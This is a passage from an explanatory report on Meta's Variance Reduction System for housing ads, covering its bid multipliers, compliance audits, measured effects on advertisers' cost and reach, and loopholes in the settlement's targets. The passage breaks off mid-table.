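Meta applies the same upward multiplier to every housing ad it adjusts. In theory, the cheapest correction gives each ad its own bonus, just large enough to close that ad's gap. Meta's single multiplier is simpler, but it can be too small where rivals bid heavily for a group and larger than necessary elsewhere.

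Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023), a less technical account, explains that the system makes the change through the pacing multiplier, which Meta already used to stop a campaign from spending its whole budget in a few days. The system starts only after enough people have seen the ad for it to measure the audience, and each new measurement reaches the controllers after a delay. It corrects the variance whether the cause is competition from retailers, Meta's own click predictions, or something else.

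### Why lowering bids helped

Timmaraju and colleagues tested one version that only raises bids and another that also lowers them. The second version lowers a bid whenever the first would leave it unchanged. The downward multiplier is the 15th percentile of the values that would have put the ad at the bottom of past auctions, so it sends the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

Lowering bids for the over-served group helps because the ad can otherwise keep winning impressions from that group. Suppose men and women have equal eligible ratios and an ad would normally get 100 impressions from men and 50 from women, a variance of 17%. If higher bids for women add 25 impressions and impressions from men stay the same, the women's share rises to 43% and the variance falls to 7%. If lower bids for men also remove 25 impressions, the ad gets 75 from each group and the variance is zero.

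The upward multiplier wins the slot about 40% of the time, while the downward one almost always loses it. A tied vote also counts as a decision to leave the bid alone, so it too seems to lower the bid. In the example with two controllers, the ad would then bid more for Black women and less for everyone else, including the white women and Black men it was also reaching too rarely. Such a system could reduce variance largely by taking impressions away.

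### Meta's own tests

Timmaraju and colleagues measured what share of housing ads with at least 300 impressions had a variance above 10%. They compared this share between ads under the system and a control group, first in the simulation and then in a two-week live test.

| Test | Version | Fall in non-conforming ads, sex | Fall in non-conforming ads, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Raises bids only | 84% | 51% |
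| Simulation | Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 68% |
| Live | Raises bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Live | Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% |

The engineers give only the relative falls, so the table does not show how uneven housing ads were to begin with. If 40% of control-group ads were outside the limit for sex, for example, a 76% fall would leave about 10% outside it. Most of the improvement came in the first few days, and the results levelled off after about two weeks.

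The live results were weaker than the simulated ones. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute this to the additional components a live service needs and to the simulator's imperfect copy of the auction. The system also improved results less for race than for sex in every test, which is not surprising, since for race it has to balance four groups instead of two and relies on estimates of who belongs to each.

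The live test is good evidence that the system reduces variance, because it ran on real ads with a control group. Meta designed and ran the test, but the later compliance figures are consistent with its result. The test is not evidence about cost, because Timmaraju and colleagues do not report how the system affected Meta's revenue, the prices advertisers paid or the number of people who saw the ads. Meta's less technical account and Austin's announcement do not report these effects either.

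Timmaraju and colleagues also do not say which version Meta put into service, or whether an advertiser pays the raised bid when it wins. Both affect who bears the cost. In the earlier example with second-price auctions, the job advertiser lost 250 cents if it paid the higher price and 100 if it did not. They write that the auction "proceeds normally" after the adjustment, which suggests that the advertiser does pay.

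### What the outside reviewer checks

The settlement required an independent reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness to check Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse, the Justice Department agreed, and Meta pays its fees. If Meta misses a target, it must explain why and what it will do about it. After two misses in a row, either side can start a dispute process that may end in court.

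Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers housing ads that finished running between January and April 2024. For each ad, Meta supplied the number of potential and actual impressions by sex and estimated race. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from these totals, and its results matched Meta's to the first decimal place. This rules out an arithmetical error, but not errors in the totals Meta supplied.

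Guidehouse had no access to data on individual users or impressions, so it could not check how Meta calculated the totals for real ads. Instead, it created 10 million fictional users and 10,000 fictional housing ads, and both firms processed this data. Meta works out each ad's eligible ratio from a daily sample of up to 6,000 users, and Guidehouse found that these samples had the same mix of sexes and races as random ones. The two firms' counts of users by race differed by at most 0.02%.

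The invented data also showed how Meta's choices affect the measurements. Meta estimated race 30 times, with fresh random numbers each time, and Guidehouse did the same without random numbers. The variance of one ad ranged from 1.7% to 12.5% across Meta's runs, so it could pass or fail both limits. Across all the ads, though, the random numbers tended to raise variance and cut coverage at the 5% limit from 58.0% to 54.6%, so they probably make Meta's results look slightly worse than they are. When Guidehouse raised the probability threshold for assigning a race from 50% to 60%, coverage at that limit fell by about one percentage point.

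Meta had also left 30,063 housing ads out of its calculation because their advertisers had put them in another special category, such as credit, even though the system had adjusted their bids. Adding them back lowered coverage for race at the 10% limit from 81.4% to 80.5% among ads with at least 300 impressions, against a target of 80.1%. Guidehouse then assumed that every ad with certain data faults had failed, which lowered the figure to 80.3%, still 0.2 percentage points above the target.

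Its margin was wider in the next period, May to August, when the same figure was 83.8%, according to the October edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). That edition is the last of the five reviews listed on the Justice Department's web page about the case, which the department last updated in January 2025.

Guidehouse checks whether Meta met the targets, so it does not assess the controllers or the multipliers. It receives each ad's total impressions but does not check whether the system reduced them, how many different people saw the ad or what the advertiser paid.

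## What Meta's system did to advertisers' costs and to reach

Meta has not published what VRS costs advertisers, but any advertiser can see how many people an ad reached and how much it cost. Imana and colleagues therefore bought the same ads twice, once with VRS and once without. With VRS, the ads reached about 10% fewer people for the same money.

### The same ad with and without the system

Meta applies VRS to every ad that an advertiser declares to be about housing. It may reject a genuine housing ad that lacks the declaration, so the researchers advertised other things and ran each ad both with and without the declaration. To their knowledge, Meta does not reject ads for carrying the declaration unnecessarily.

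The researchers chose six ads that seemed likely to reach uneven audiences. They expected Meta to show an ad for a hair product mainly to Black women and an ad for golf mainly to white men. Two more ads were for education, where they had found racial bias in an earlier study. The last two were for insurance and financial products, which Meta planned to bring under VRS in 2025.

The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's race and sex. Each list they uploaded held 30,000 people, split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Like Ali and colleagues, they drew Black and white voters from different parts of the state, so that a viewer's location would indicate race.

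Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and was set to optimize for clicks. The ads averaged about 1,500 impressions and none received fewer than 1,100, so all were well above the 300 at which the settlement's targets begin to apply. The two copies of each ad went to different lists so they wouldn't bid against each other for the same people. The researchers tested each of the six ads for race and for sex on three sets of lists, for a total of 36 pairs.

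### What $20 bought

VRS met the settlement's requirements. Variance by race was above 10% without VRS in all 18 pairs that tested race, and VRS brought it below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. For example, the audience for the hair-product ad went from 60–65% Black to 43–44%. There was less variance by sex to correct, since it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs that tested sex.

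To calculate variance, the researchers needed the eligible ratio, which only Meta knows. They estimated it as the average audience of all their ads under VRS, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This is circular, because a system that missed its target by the same margin every time would look perfect. But an independent check supports the estimate. The accounts Meta matched to the lists were about 43% Black and 45% male, because it found accounts for some groups more often than for others. Reach and cost don't depend on the estimate.

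Across the 36 pairs, VRS cut average reach by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. With that average loss, a $20 ad that would have reached 1,000 people reaches about 902, which raises the price per 1,000 people by 11%, to $22.18. The reported rise is slightly larger, probably because averaging percentage increases gives extra weight to the pairs that lost the most reach. For example, with the same spending, an ad that loses 20% of its reach costs 25% more per person, while one that gains 20% costs only 17% less.

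At the same rates, a landlord whose $500 used to reach 25,000 people would now reach about 22,500. Reaching the other 2,500 would cost roughly another $55, or more if each extra person cost more to reach than the last.

### When both groups lose

Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the six pairs of hair-product ads. Under VRS, men and women both lost reach in all three pairs that tested sex, and Black and white users both lost reach in one of the three that tested race. In another race pair, one group lost heavily without a matching gain for the other.

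This is levelling down, but in the earlier auction example the platform dropped the job ad and the employer kept its money. Here the advertiser reached fewer people in both groups for the same budget.

In the race pair where both groups lost reach, VRS raised white users' share of the hair ad's impressions from 35–40% to about 56%. If the people reached divided between the races much as the impressions did, total reach in that pair must have fallen by nearly 30% or more for white users to lose reach despite their larger share. Some losses were therefore probably much larger than the 9.82% average.

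The likely cause is the discount Meta gives to ads it expects a user to like. A hair-product ad aimed at Black women costs little to show to them. When VRS shifts the ad towards other people, the advertiser loses much of the discount and has to outbid rivals at closer to full price, so the budget runs out sooner. VRS corrects for race and sex at once, so the correction for race probably explains why both men and women lost reach in ads that needed little correction for sex.

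In the version of the paper presented in 2025, the researchers miscalculated the effect of VRS on men's reach and on the cost of reaching men. They later corrected both, and the figures given here are the corrected ones. Three of the four cases of levelling down depend on men having lost as well as women, so the correction could have changed the finding, but it still holds. The researchers list no error in the averages for all 36 pairs.

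### How far to trust the 12%

The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Imana and colleagues assigned people to the lists at random, so neither copy of an ad had a systematic advantage, but a rival who happened to bid heavily for one list could still distort the result for a single pair. Averaging more pairs reduces this distortion, so the finding about hair products, which averages six pairs, is weaker than the finding about cost, which averages 36. Imana and colleagues give no margin of error for either average.

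The tests were also short. VRS needs a few hours of delivery before it starts adjusting bids, so each ad spent some of its $20 uncorrected. Timmaraju and colleagues found that the system's results took about two weeks to settle. A longer campaign would spend a larger share of its budget under VRS, which should raise the average cost. But VRS would also have more time to correct an early imbalance, and could do so with cheaper impressions. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

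Experiments by Ali and colleagues imply that an ad's budget affects how much skew VRS has to correct, so results at $20 can't simply be scaled up to larger budgets.

The housing label might also change things other than VRS. It triggers the targeting limits Austin describes, but those should not matter here because both copies of each ad used uploaded lists with the same make-up. Outsiders still can't rule out a less visible change, such as different click predictions for labelled ads. The researchers also ran the hair ad with job and credit labels, which altered its audience much less than the housing label did. If those ads cost no more than unlabelled ones, the label alone would be unlikely to explain the 12%, but the paper doesn't compare their costs.

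The voters' locations may also have distorted the results. If advertising is more expensive in the areas that supplied the white voters, moving the hair ad towards white users would look more costly than it is. The researchers could have tested this by swapping the areas, but they didn't because it would have doubled their costs and an earlier study had found that swapping made little difference. The problem should partly cancel out across the six ads, since VRS would move the golf ad in the opposite direction.

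Two doubts remain about what the 12% figure means. First, the researchers measured the cost of reaching a person, because they wanted to know who learns of an opportunity, but they had told Meta to optimize for clicks. An advertiser who wants clicks may have lost more than 12%, since VRS tends to move impressions towards people Meta considers less likely to click. Second, the ads were not for housing, and the researchers picked most of them because they expected skewed delivery. Many real housing ads may need little correction, so the average landlord may pay less than 12% extra.

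### Splitting the budget instead

The extra cost is harder to defend if another way of balancing an audience costs less. Imana and colleagues tested a much simpler method. They split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined result with a single $20 ad under VRS. They made 36 comparisons, using the same six ads.

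In the vast majority of comparisons, the split budget reached more people than VRS did among Black users, white users, men and women. It also cost less per person reached. The researchers conclude that VRS's extra cost comes from Meta's design and that the settlement's goal could be met without it.

One objection, which the paper acknowledges, is that spending equally on men and women does not guarantee equal audiences. If it costs $10 to reach 1,000 men and $20 to reach 1,000 women, spending $10 on each sex reaches 1,000 men and only 500 women. Splitting the budget equally might then seem to cost little because it corrects less of the imbalance.

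But this objection is weak where the split reached more people from both groups than VRS did. Suppose $20 reaches 600 men and 600 women with VRS, and 1,000 men and 700 women with the split. The advertiser could cut its spending on men until the split reached only 700 of them. It would then reach equal numbers of men and women, and more of each than with VRS, with money left over.

Splitting probably works better because it sets a separate bid level for each group. Meta adjusts the bids in the white women's campaign until the campaign spends its $5, starting with the women who are cheapest to reach. This is closer to the theoretically cheapest correction than VRS's single multiplier is. Splitting did better even though Gelauff and colleagues had found that dividing a campaign into smaller ones raised the cost of each vote their ads produced.

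The split had an advantage too, because the researchers knew each person's race and sex from voter records, while VRS has to estimate from users' behaviour who belongs to an under-served group. Gelauff and colleagues found that Facebook's own data was far less accurate than voter records for reaching African American voters, so a split based on that data might lose much of its lead.

Timing may also be a problem. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) list the VRS ads from the paired test as a source for the comparison with splitting as well, in *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts*, a page that indexes their published data. If the split campaigns ran on other days, prices may have changed in between.

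### Who could split a budget

Landlords and employers could not use this method themselves, because Meta does not let them target by sex and does not tell them users' race. The researchers could use it only because their ads were for other things. They suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, as some of its tools already do for other purposes, and infer race the way VRS does.

Timmaraju and colleagues designed VRS to adjust bids without using any individual's race or sex. To split budgets, Meta would have to sort individual users by estimated race before showing them a housing ad. Some of VRS's extra cost may therefore come from protecting users' privacy, and a regulator who wanted the cheaper method would have to decide whether to give up that protection.

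The number of campaigns could also become a problem. Meta uses four racial groups, so splitting a $20 budget by race and sex would require eight campaigns with $2.50 each. Adding six age bands would make 48 campaigns with about 42 cents each.

### Does balance still cost something?

Imana and colleagues showed that VRS is more expensive than it has to be, but they compared the split with VRS and not with uncorrected ads, so their result can't show that balance adds no cost. Corpus and Koenecke tested for an added cost on Google Search, which has no equivalent of VRS, after finding that the state agency's click campaign leaned towards men.

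Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and does not let advertisers target unknown users on their own. Splitting ads by sex would therefore miss these users. People with little online history, who tend to be poorer, are more likely to be labeled unknown. For six weeks in early 2025, Corpus and Koenecke alternated between two arrangements. In one, a campaign for women ran alongside a campaign for men and unknown users. In the other, a campaign for men ran alongside one for women and unknown users. They gave half the budget to each sex.

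The table shows the results for the click campaigns, counting only users whose sex Google had inferred.

| Campaigns | Men's share of spending | Men's share of impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Original, aimed at everyone | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| One sex plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| One sex only | 49.9% | 52.2% |

Spending on the campaigns aimed only at men and those aimed only at women was almost equal, but men still received more of the impressions because women cost more to reach. To reach both equally, the agency would have had to spend more on women.

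Splitting also raised costs substantially. The more narrowly a campaign targeted people, the more the agency paid per 1,000 impressions, and campaigns for one sex were the most expensive. Including unknown users reduced the cost but left more of the skew in place. Part of the increase may be seasonal, because the original campaign ran from April to November 2024 and the split campaigns ran in January and February.

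On this evidence, some of the 12% that Imana and colleagues measured is probably due to balance itself, and some to Meta's particular design. Nobody has measured how much is due to each. A direct test would run three copies of each ad on Facebook at the same time, one with no correction, one under VRS and one with a split budget.

### What Meta gained or lost

The paired test measures the effect on the advertiser but not on Meta. Each ad had a $20 budget with or without VRS, so Meta earned about the same from it. The effect on Meta depends on the other advertisers, who took the slots the ad gave up and lost the ones it gained. Imana and colleagues could not see what those advertisers paid.

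The earlier auction example shows how much this can matter. Without a rule, the job advertiser spent 200 cents to reach 100 men. Suppose its budget is fixed at that amount and the platform now makes it reach equal numbers of men and women. As before, the retailer pays 1 cent for each man the job advertiser gives up and normally 4 cents for each woman the retailer keeps.

| | People the job ad reaches | Job advertiser pays | Retailer pays | Platform collects |
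|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Job advertiser pays 4 per woman | 67 | 200 | 333 | 533 |
| Job advertiser pays 7 per woman | 44 | 200 | 389 | 589 |
| The same, and the raised bid also sets the retailer's price | 44 | 200 | 622 | 822 |

In both of the last two rows, the job advertiser reaches 44 people for 200 cents, but the platform loses 11 cents in one and gains 222 cents in the other. Researchers who record only the job advertiser's results can't distinguish the two cases, however many ads they buy.

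A rise in cost also doesn't show whether Meta charges advertisers for the higher bids it makes on their behalf. In the example, the cost per person rises from 2 cents to 4.5 cents if the job advertiser pays the raised price, and to 3 cents if it does not. The cost rises in both cases because the rule replaces users who are cheap to reach with more expensive ones.

Meta could answer these questions from its own records, but it does not appear to have replied publicly to the study. Imana and colleagues won a best paper award for it at the 2025 conference, yet nobody seems to have repeated the paired test. Doing so would not take privileged access or much money, as the 72 ads had a combined budget of $1,440. Upturn writes that VRS "unnecessarily increases cost to advertisers", but its explainer summarises the same experiments, with feedback from two of the researchers, so it adds no independent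 evidence.

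## How advertisers respond

If the paired test on six ads is representative, a landlord under VRS pays about 12% more to reach each person. The landlord can pay the higher price, spend less, advertise elsewhere, leave the housing label off the ad, or choose an audience that VRS needs to correct less. Nobody appears to have published data on how housing, job and credit advertisers responded. The paired test can't show this because the researchers fixed every budget at $20 in advance.

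The closest evidence is on how advertisers responded when a privacy rule made their targeting worse. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask users for permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites. Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, cite press reports that 80% to 85% of users who were asked refused. Meta lost much of its off-site data, the records of what people do outside its own apps, such as buying shoes on a shop's website. It had used this data to predict who would buy.

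Like a fairness rule, Apple's limits suddenly reduced what advertisers' money bought, and advertisers could not prevent this. But the limits affected advertisers in every industry and hid which sales their ads had produced, whereas VRS covers three kinds of ad and does not hide that information.

### What worse targeting costs

In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2024), Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues experimented on the live campaigns of more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. The campaigns normally used off-site data to find likely buyers. For a small share of each campaign's traffic, the researchers had Meta look for likely clickers instead, which takes no off-site data. They also withheld the ads from some randomly chosen users so they could count only the customers who bought because of the ads.

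The median cost of such a customer rose 31%, from $38.16 with off-site data to $49.93 without it. An advertiser with the median budget of $1,259 a week would win 25 customers without the data instead of 33. About one campaign in ten would have done better without it, possibly because Meta had been showing its ads to people who were going to buy anyway.

| Advertisers | Customers per $1,000 with off-site data | Customers lost without it | Cost per customer |
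|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller half | 80.9 | 17.6 | $12 to $16 (up 28%) |
| Larger half | 13.5 | 3.8 | $74 to $103 (up 39%) |

Wernerfelt and colleagues conclude that losing the data hurts small advertisers much more than large ones. Small advertisers do lose more customers per dollar, but their costs rise by a smaller percentage. Which comparison matters depends on what a customer is worth to each firm, and the experiment did not measure that.

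Two of the four researchers worked at Meta. The company had an interest in showing that off-site data is valuable, but it had no right to block the paper over its results. The experiment may also overstate what Apple's limits cost in practice because, as Aridor and colleagues point out, Meta still uses its remaining data to aim ads at likely buyers.

### Spending less or leaving

In *Digital Advertising and Market Structure*, Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues (2025) used Meta's records on 1.4 million US advertisers. They measured an industry's exposure to Apple's tracking change as the share of its Meta spending that had gone to users who later refused tracking, which ranged from about 31% for eSports to 65% for clothes shops. After the change, ad spending in the most exposed tenth of industries fell by about 28% relative to the least exposed tenth, and net exit from advertising on Meta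 rose by about 50%. Advertisers spending less than roughly $500,000 a year were affected more than bigger ones.

A 28% fall looks too large for higher costs alone to explain. The two groups' exposure differed by about 30 percentage points, so if costs rise in proportion to exposure, the 31% from the experiment implies that costs rose only about 9% more in the most exposed industries. Some advertisers may have left because they could no longer see which sales came from their ads. Changes in shopping as the pandemic eased may also have affected clothes shops differently from telephone companies. So although the 9% rise in costs is close to the 12% measured for VRS, the 28% fall doesn't show that VRS cuts spending on housing ads by a quarter.

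When many advertisers cut back, the price of ads may fall, which offsets part of their loss. *Estimating the Value of Retargeting in the Online Advertising Market* (Fang and Kawaguchi, 2025) simulates a ban on retargeting, which means showing people ads based on their earlier visits to an advertiser's site. In the simulation, expected bids fell by 30% for Android users and 50% for Windows users.

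*Advertising Platforms and Privacy*, published in *Marketing Science*, models a monopoly platform that sets its own ad rates. When privacy limits make targeting less precise, some ads reach people who prefer a rival's product but would accept the advertised one. The platform lowers its rates to keep firms from buying fewer ads. Competing firms then pass the savings on through lower product prices, and customers who are flexible about what they buy are likely to be better off. If the platform can't change its rates, both it and consumers do better without the privacy limits.

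The evidence from Apple's limits does not show that customers gained. Deisenroth and colleagues found that product prices rose by 2.9% in the most exposed industries relative to the least exposed, while the number of businesses fell by 1%. This does not refute the model, because a comparison between industries would not detect a fall in ad rates that helped all of them.

Landlords and employers can expect little relief of this kind, because the retailers they bid against are outside VRS and have no reason to bid less. A landlord's position is closer to that of an advertiser in Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment, where each advertiser's targeting got worse while its rivals' stayed the same.

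### Paying the higher price

Among the more than 2,000 advertisers in Aridor and colleagues' data, Meta's share of online ad spending fell only from 73% to about 68% after 2021. These firms also barely moved towards click campaigns, which Apple's tracking limits did not affect. An executive at the ad agency VMLY&R told the trade publication Digiday that clients still depended on Meta and Google "despite softening in performance."

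A landlord may bear the cost of Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) without noticing it. Meta reports how many people an ad reached and what it cost, but not what it would have cost without VRS. A landlord who advertises only flats also has no uncorrected ads to compare it with. Auto-bidding tends to spend the whole budget either way, so a landlord who does nothing pays the same but reaches fewer people.

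Some advertisers may spend more when each enquiry costs more. A landlord with one flat to let needs a certain number of enquiries, and may sensibly raise the budget until enough people reply. An employer with fifty vacancies and a fixed recruitment budget can't do that. The models in which employers leave the market assume that each advertiser stops buying once an ad costs more than it is worth, which leaves out landlords and employers who will pay much more to fill a vacancy.

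### Moving the budget elsewhere

The 5 percentage points of spending that Meta lost in Aridor and colleagues' data went to Google, and almost none went to TikTok. Google replaced only part of what the firms had lost. In the final version of their paper (2025), they estimate that online retailers who depended heavily on Meta earned 8% to 40% less revenue after Apple's change than less dependent ones. The range is wide because the estimate depends on the method. Smaller firms bore most of the loss.

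Switching platforms could help advertisers escape VRS more easily than Apple's limits. Apple's limits also hurt other platforms that relied on tracking inside iPhone apps, but VRS exists only on Meta, so an employer can avoid it by moving to Google Search. Employers and landlords can also use job boards and property sites, which the data on online retailers does not cover.

If advertisers do move their ads off Meta, the rule's effect on who sees those ads becomes harder to judge. The ads that remain would have balanced audiences, and Meta's compliance figures would look as good as before, but some of the people VRS was meant to reach would no longer see the ads that left.

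### Leaving the label off

An advertiser who does not declare that an ad is about housing, jobs or credit escapes both VRS and Meta's limits on targeting, unless Meta notices. No published audit seems to measure how often this happens. ProPublica reports that it kept finding job ads that excluded older people after Facebook removed age targeting for job ads in 2019. Declared ads should not have been able to exclude people by age, so some employers had probably not declared theirs.

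The best-measured parallel is political advertising, where advertisers must also declare their ads. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook looks for undeclared ads. Software reviews every ad before it runs, staff review some, and Facebook blocks any undeclared political ads they find. If one gets through, software or a user's complaint can still flag it later, and Facebook then switches it off and may restrict the advertiser.

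Le Pochat and colleagues collected 33.8 million ads that ran between July 2020 and February 2021. To find political ads that Facebook had missed, they looked at the pages of politicians, parties and other clearly political groups, which must declare all their ads. These pages ran 122,973 undeclared ads, and Facebook caught 6,010 (4.9%) of them within two weeks.

The researchers could not see the ads that the first review had stopped, so Facebook may catch more than one undeclared ad in twenty. Facebook reported that before the 2020 election it rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at US users from advertisers who had not completed its authorisation process. Most political advertisers declared their ads. The missed ads made up 4.5% of all ads from plainly political pages, though the share was under 1% in the United States and reached 45% in Malaysia.

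Facebook also switched off many ads that were not political. Le Pochat and colleagues examined 300 US ads that Facebook had caught. They judged that 55% fell outside Facebook's own definition of political and 22% fell within it, and could not agree on the rest. Some errors seem to come from matching words, as with a shop called Mayors. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, by the same team, reports that 83% of decisions were wrong, counting only ads that Facebook or the researchers considered political. That figure leaves out the far larger number of ads that Facebook correctly left alone.

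*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) reports similar results from an earlier test, in which six people tried to place 238 ads on Facebook in 2018 for things like Veterans Day events and national parks. Facebook wrongly refused ten. Google refused none of the ads it received, but the test included no ads that broke the rules, so Google may simply have checked less.

Advertisers declare fewer political ads when declaring has worse consequences for them. After the November 2020 election, Facebook temporarily banned political ads in the United States, so an advertiser who declared a political ad could not run it. That is a much stronger reason not to declare than a 12% higher price. During the ban, 1,018 advertisers who had previously declared all their ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

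The penalties were weak. Facebook later deleted 3.3% of the pages whose undeclared ads it had caught, compared with 7.2% of all the pages in the study. The 75 pages with the most caught ads all kept advertising.

Some advertisers fail to declare their ads without meaning to evade the rules. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) found Brazilian advertisers who had not declared their ads to Facebook, even though the ads carried the disclaimer that Brazilian election law requires. An advertiser trying to hide an ad's purpose would be unlikely to include the disclaimer. Small landlords may likewise not know that they have to tick a box to declare their ads.

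Meta's software may be better at detecting housing ads than political ones, because a flat to let is easier to recognise than a "social issue". But it would have to detect them quickly. Half of the political ads Facebook caught had already run for nearly two days, and a landlord may find a tenant in that time.

### Rebuilding the audience

An advertiser can declare an ad and still shape its audience, because VRS only makes the people who see an ad match the people the advertiser chose to target. Until 2019, Facebook relied mostly on removing targeting options in batches. ProPublica showed in 2016 that landlords could exclude Black users from housing ads, and Facebook promised to review such ads. A year later, ProPublica could still exclude African Americans, Muslims and people interested in wheelchair ramps. In August 2018, Facebook removed 5,000 more options.

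Under its March 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook moved housing, job and credit ads to a separate portal. There it removed the options to target by age, sex and "ethnic affinity", its label for users it associated with a particular ethnic group. It also removed targeting options that described, or appeared to be related to, characteristics such as race, religion, disability and family status. Facebook replaced its tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, but the new tool was almost as racially skewed, according to *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019).

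Removing options that sound sensitive leaves others that sound harmless but serve as proxies, meaning that they pick out much the same people. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, measured how well interests do this. They uploaded lists of white, Black, Democratic and Republican voters from southern states, and used Facebook's planning tool to estimate how many people on each list had a given interest. They then calculated

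skew = (share of group A with the interest − share of group B with it) ÷ (sum of the two shares)

The skew runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the interest is equally common in both groups. For example, 12.3% of the Republicans and 5.2% of the Democrats had an interest in the musician Ted Nugent, which gives a skew of 0.40.

Skews by race were much larger. The Shade Room, a celebrity news outlet, had a skew of −0.88 between white and Black users, meaning the interest was about 16 times as common among Black users. If an advertiser targeted it in a place with five white users for every Black one, about three quarters of those eligible would be Black. An interest can track race even when its label is wrong. Facebook was much more likely to list Black users as interested in the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club*, probably because it had confused the film with a radio show of the same name. Someone checking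 the options by name would see no reason to remove it.

In the month before the 2022 US midterm elections, political advertisers spent $1.2 million on ads targeting The Shade Room's followers and $3.7 million on ads excluding people interested in the musician Kid Rock, an interest more common among white users and Republicans. These sums overlap because one ad can use many interests. Sapiezynski and colleagues expect employers and landlords to use proxies too, though the portal gives housing advertisers fewer options. Outsiders can't check because Meta publishes targeting data only for political advertisers.

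Advertisers can also use proxies to make ad delivery fairer. Employers on Meta can't use the separate bids for men and women that Livni Navon and colleagues propose, but an employer whose job ad was reaching too few women could try targeting interests that are more common among women, if the portal still offers any.

Advertisers can also use location as a proxy for race, but uploaded lists are probably more precise, as Gelauff and colleagues found when they tried to reach African American voters. At least in tests of VRS, Meta still accepted uploaded lists for ads labeled as housing. The lists in those tests were balanced, but Meta's variance calculation doesn't require that. If a landlord uploads a list of former tenants who are 90% white, the eligible audience is about 90% white, and VRS would steer the ad's actual audience toward the same share.

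A landlord who builds such a list to exclude people breaks the law, but one who wants more tenants like the last ones may not realise that the list excludes people. Either may also avoid much of the extra cost of VRS, because the system has little left to correct.

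## How platforms pass on or avoid the cost

Landlords can avoid part of the cost of the Variance Reduction System (VRS) by not labeling their ads as housing ads or by uploading a list of past tenants. Meta has more options because it built the system, runs the auction and chooses which products to sell. Advertisers already seem to pay for much of the correction through a higher cost per person reached. Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department would also let the company correct much less than the targets suggest.

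### What the targets count

The settlement measures impressions, so showing an ad again to the same person counts as much as showing it to somebody new. Imana and colleagues imagine an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Each sex gets 100 impressions, which counts as perfect balance if the eligible audience is half men and half women.

The same thing could happen with real ads without anyone intending it, since the women who saw Lambrecht and Tucker's careers ad tended to see it more often than the men who saw it. Repetition may also be the cheapest way to correct a gender imbalance in an ad's delivery. If retailers bid heavily for most women but ignore a few, the platform can close the gap by showing the ad to those few repeatedly.

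Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance in reach instead. Meta already tells advertisers how many men and women an ad reached, so the change looks easy for sex. It is harder for race because Meta keeps only totals, which don't show whether the same person appears twice.

Coverage has a similar weakness, because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as an ad with a million. Under the final targets, Meta may leave 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions outside the 10% limit for race, and the settlement doesn't restrict which ones.

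Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using about 33,000 political ads that ran in the United States in 2024, because Meta publishes impressions for political ads but not for housing ads. A small number of large ads accounted for most of the 1.3 billion impressions. The table shows the share of all impressions that would escape correction if Meta exempted the largest ads, and if it exempted ads at random.

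| Share of ads exempt | Impressions exempt, largest ads | Impressions exempt, random ads |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (10% limit for race) | 78.9% | 19% |
| 39% (5% limit for race) | 90.3% | 39% |

About half of the ads in the second row would still have to meet the 10% limit, so that row describes looser correction rather than a complete exemption.

These figures show what the terms allow, not that Meta exempts large ads. Housing ads may also be less concentrated than political ones, although Imana and colleagues think the pattern is similar. Guidehouse's review of May to August 2024 provides slight evidence against selective treatment. In that review, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% limit for race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. If Meta were neglecting larger ads in general, the first figure should be the lower one. But 1,000 impressions cost only about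 $13 in the paired test, so the comparison doesn't show how the very largest campaigns fared.

Requiring Meta to meet the coverage target separately for small, medium and large ads would settle the matter, as would having the reviewer, Guidehouse, compare the size of the ads that pass with the size of those that fail. Guidehouse already receives each ad's total impressions, so it could compare ads by impressions without any new data. To compare them by spending, it would need to ask Meta for the figures.

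To rule out levelling down, Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that an ad get at least as many impressions with VRS as it would without. Meta can't observe how many impressions the ad would have got without VRS, so it would have to estimate the number, perhaps by leaving a small random group of users out of VRS.

Upturn also points out that the targets measure race and sex separately, so they can miss disparities between combinations of the two. Suppose an ad's eligible audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If Meta shows the ad only to Black men and white women, half of the people who see it are Black and half are female, so variance is zero for both traits, but no Black woman sees the ad. Measuring variance across the four combined groups would reveal this. VRS also ignores other traits that anti-discrimination law protects, such as disability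 and national origin.

Upturn also proposes that Meta stop basing the target on past ad delivery, which Meta's own algorithm shaped. If Meta shows women fewer ads of every kind, their target share of housing ads falls too. Counting eligible people instead of their past impressions would avoid this.

### Weaker correction for job and credit ads

The settlement's targets apply only to housing ads. Meta chose to extend VRS to job and credit ads, and says the system is the same in all three areas. Imana and colleagues tested this by running their hair-product ad with each label, on three different audiences.

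| Label on the ad | Share of impressions shown to Black users |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
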